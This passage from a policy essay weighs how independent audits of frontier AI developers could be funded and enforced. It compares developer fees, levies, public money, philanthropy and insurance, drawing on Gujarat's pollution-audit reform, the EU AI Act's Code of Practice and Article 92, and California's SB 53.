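As a safeguard, other industries commonly cap the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. If every client paid the same, an AI auditor would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. That is most of the world's frontier developers, so an auditor that works only on frontier AI could rarely lose a client without exceeding the limit.

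### Where the money could come from

When Brundage and colleagues wrote, philanthropy and payments from developers provided most of the money for AI evaluation organisations.

**Developer fees** are the simplest source of funding. Revenue grows with the number of models, the companies that create the risk pay for checking it, and the same contract can cover the auditor's access. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings from a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with those from an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Developer fees are tolerable for a rerun of a public test, because others can repeat the work, but not for a confidential audit that decides whether a model is safe to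 release.

**A levy** would have all developers pay into a fund that hires the auditors. This comes closest to the Gujarat reform, and it needn't be large. If frontier developers together had $100 billion in revenue, $12 million would be 12 cents for every $1,000. The main difficulty is making everyone pay. A developer could threaten to leave a voluntary fund after a bad audit, which would give it some of the influence the fund was supposed to remove. A compulsory levy needs a law. In either case, the people who run the fund also have to be independent, since developers may try to choose them.

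**Public money** frees auditors from needing clients and can pay for work that requires security clearance. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, which is far more than the non-profits have. But a government may want its own country's developers to succeed, and it can cut the auditor's budget after an election or an unwelcome finding. Public funding also doesn't guarantee public reporting, which Brundage and colleagues describe as uncommon for government assessments, with the UK institute as a partial exception.

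**Philanthropy** lets an evaluator test models without being asked and publish results that no client would pay for. It suits private test pools, better statistical methods and random checks of public claims. But grants end and donors change their priorities, so an evaluator may not be able to promise the same audit rate in three years. A donor may also own shares in a developer. Unlike a contract or a law, a grant doesn't give the evaluator access to the developer's files.

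Brundage and colleagues think insurers are another possibility worth considering, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That is a good reason to trust an insurer's judgement about ordinary losses, but a weaker one for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer has little reason to distinguish between a $1 billion disaster and a $100 billion one.

For audits of dangerous capabilities, a compulsory levy with random assignment and rechecks has the strongest case, because it is the only one of these arrangements that resembles something researchers have tested and found to work. The evidence comes from one industry in one Indian state, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any particular model, partly because there is so little research. Still, the levy's known problems arise in setting it up, whereas developer fees give auditors a reason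 to be lenient in every report.

### What happens after a bad finding

In Gujarat, auditors couldn't punish anyone. Their reports mattered because the regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were a closure warning or a disconnection. For factories that exceeded the limit by less than half, the figure was below 10%. Honest audits made all violations more visible, but only the worst were likely to lead to a serious penalty, which probably explains why the dirtiest factories cleaned up after the reform and the others hardly changed.

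Outside evaluators of AI work under several kinds of arrangement, which differ in who would act.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What it may inspect | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | Developer | Developer or donors | What the contract allows | The developer decides what to change, and may control publication |
| Voluntary test by a public institute | Developer and institute agree | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to share | The institute can advise the developer |
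| EU Code of Practice | Developer, from qualified assessors | Usually developer or donors | What the evaluation requires | The developer must take it into account in managing the risk |
| European Commission's own evaluation | Commission | Taxpayers | The model, including its source code | The Commission can order changes or have the model withdrawn |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but following it helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must obtain independent outside evaluations unless they cannot find qualified assessors. This exception could matter a lot while there are so few assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, most leading Western developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

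The European Commission can also examine models itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can do so if the developer's information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

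This is the only arrangement in the table in which the developer has no say over the evaluator and the body that receives the findings can enforce them. But it only allows the Commission to investigate particular cases and doesn't commit it to auditing a certain share of reports. A developer that expects the Commission to act only after something looks wrong can still report a falsely reassuring result.

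Under California's SB 53, large frontier AI developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire any. Dave and colleagues class it as a transparency mandate, along with New York's RAISE Act. A law can also require regular independent audits, but Gujarat's factories were already required to have them when their auditors were reporting false numbers. Such a law needs to specify who assigns the auditor, who pays it and who rechecks its work, because letting the developer decide all three would recreate Gujarat's old system.

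Before it starts work, an evaluator under contract can ask for the right to publish its overall verdict without the developer's permission, while letting the developer correct factual errors and remove trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, so the staff responsible for a launch can't suppress it. They also recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise a developer with something to hide would do better to refuse access and receive an incomplete report than to grant it and receive a bad one.

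They also propose an oversight body for the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could inspect completed audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would give careful evaluators some protection from competitors that offer cheaper and more lenient audits. Auditors would also have to worry about how the oversight body might respond to their work, as well as the developer. In Gujarat, engineering colleges gave auditors a similar concern by making unannounced visits to repeat their measurements.
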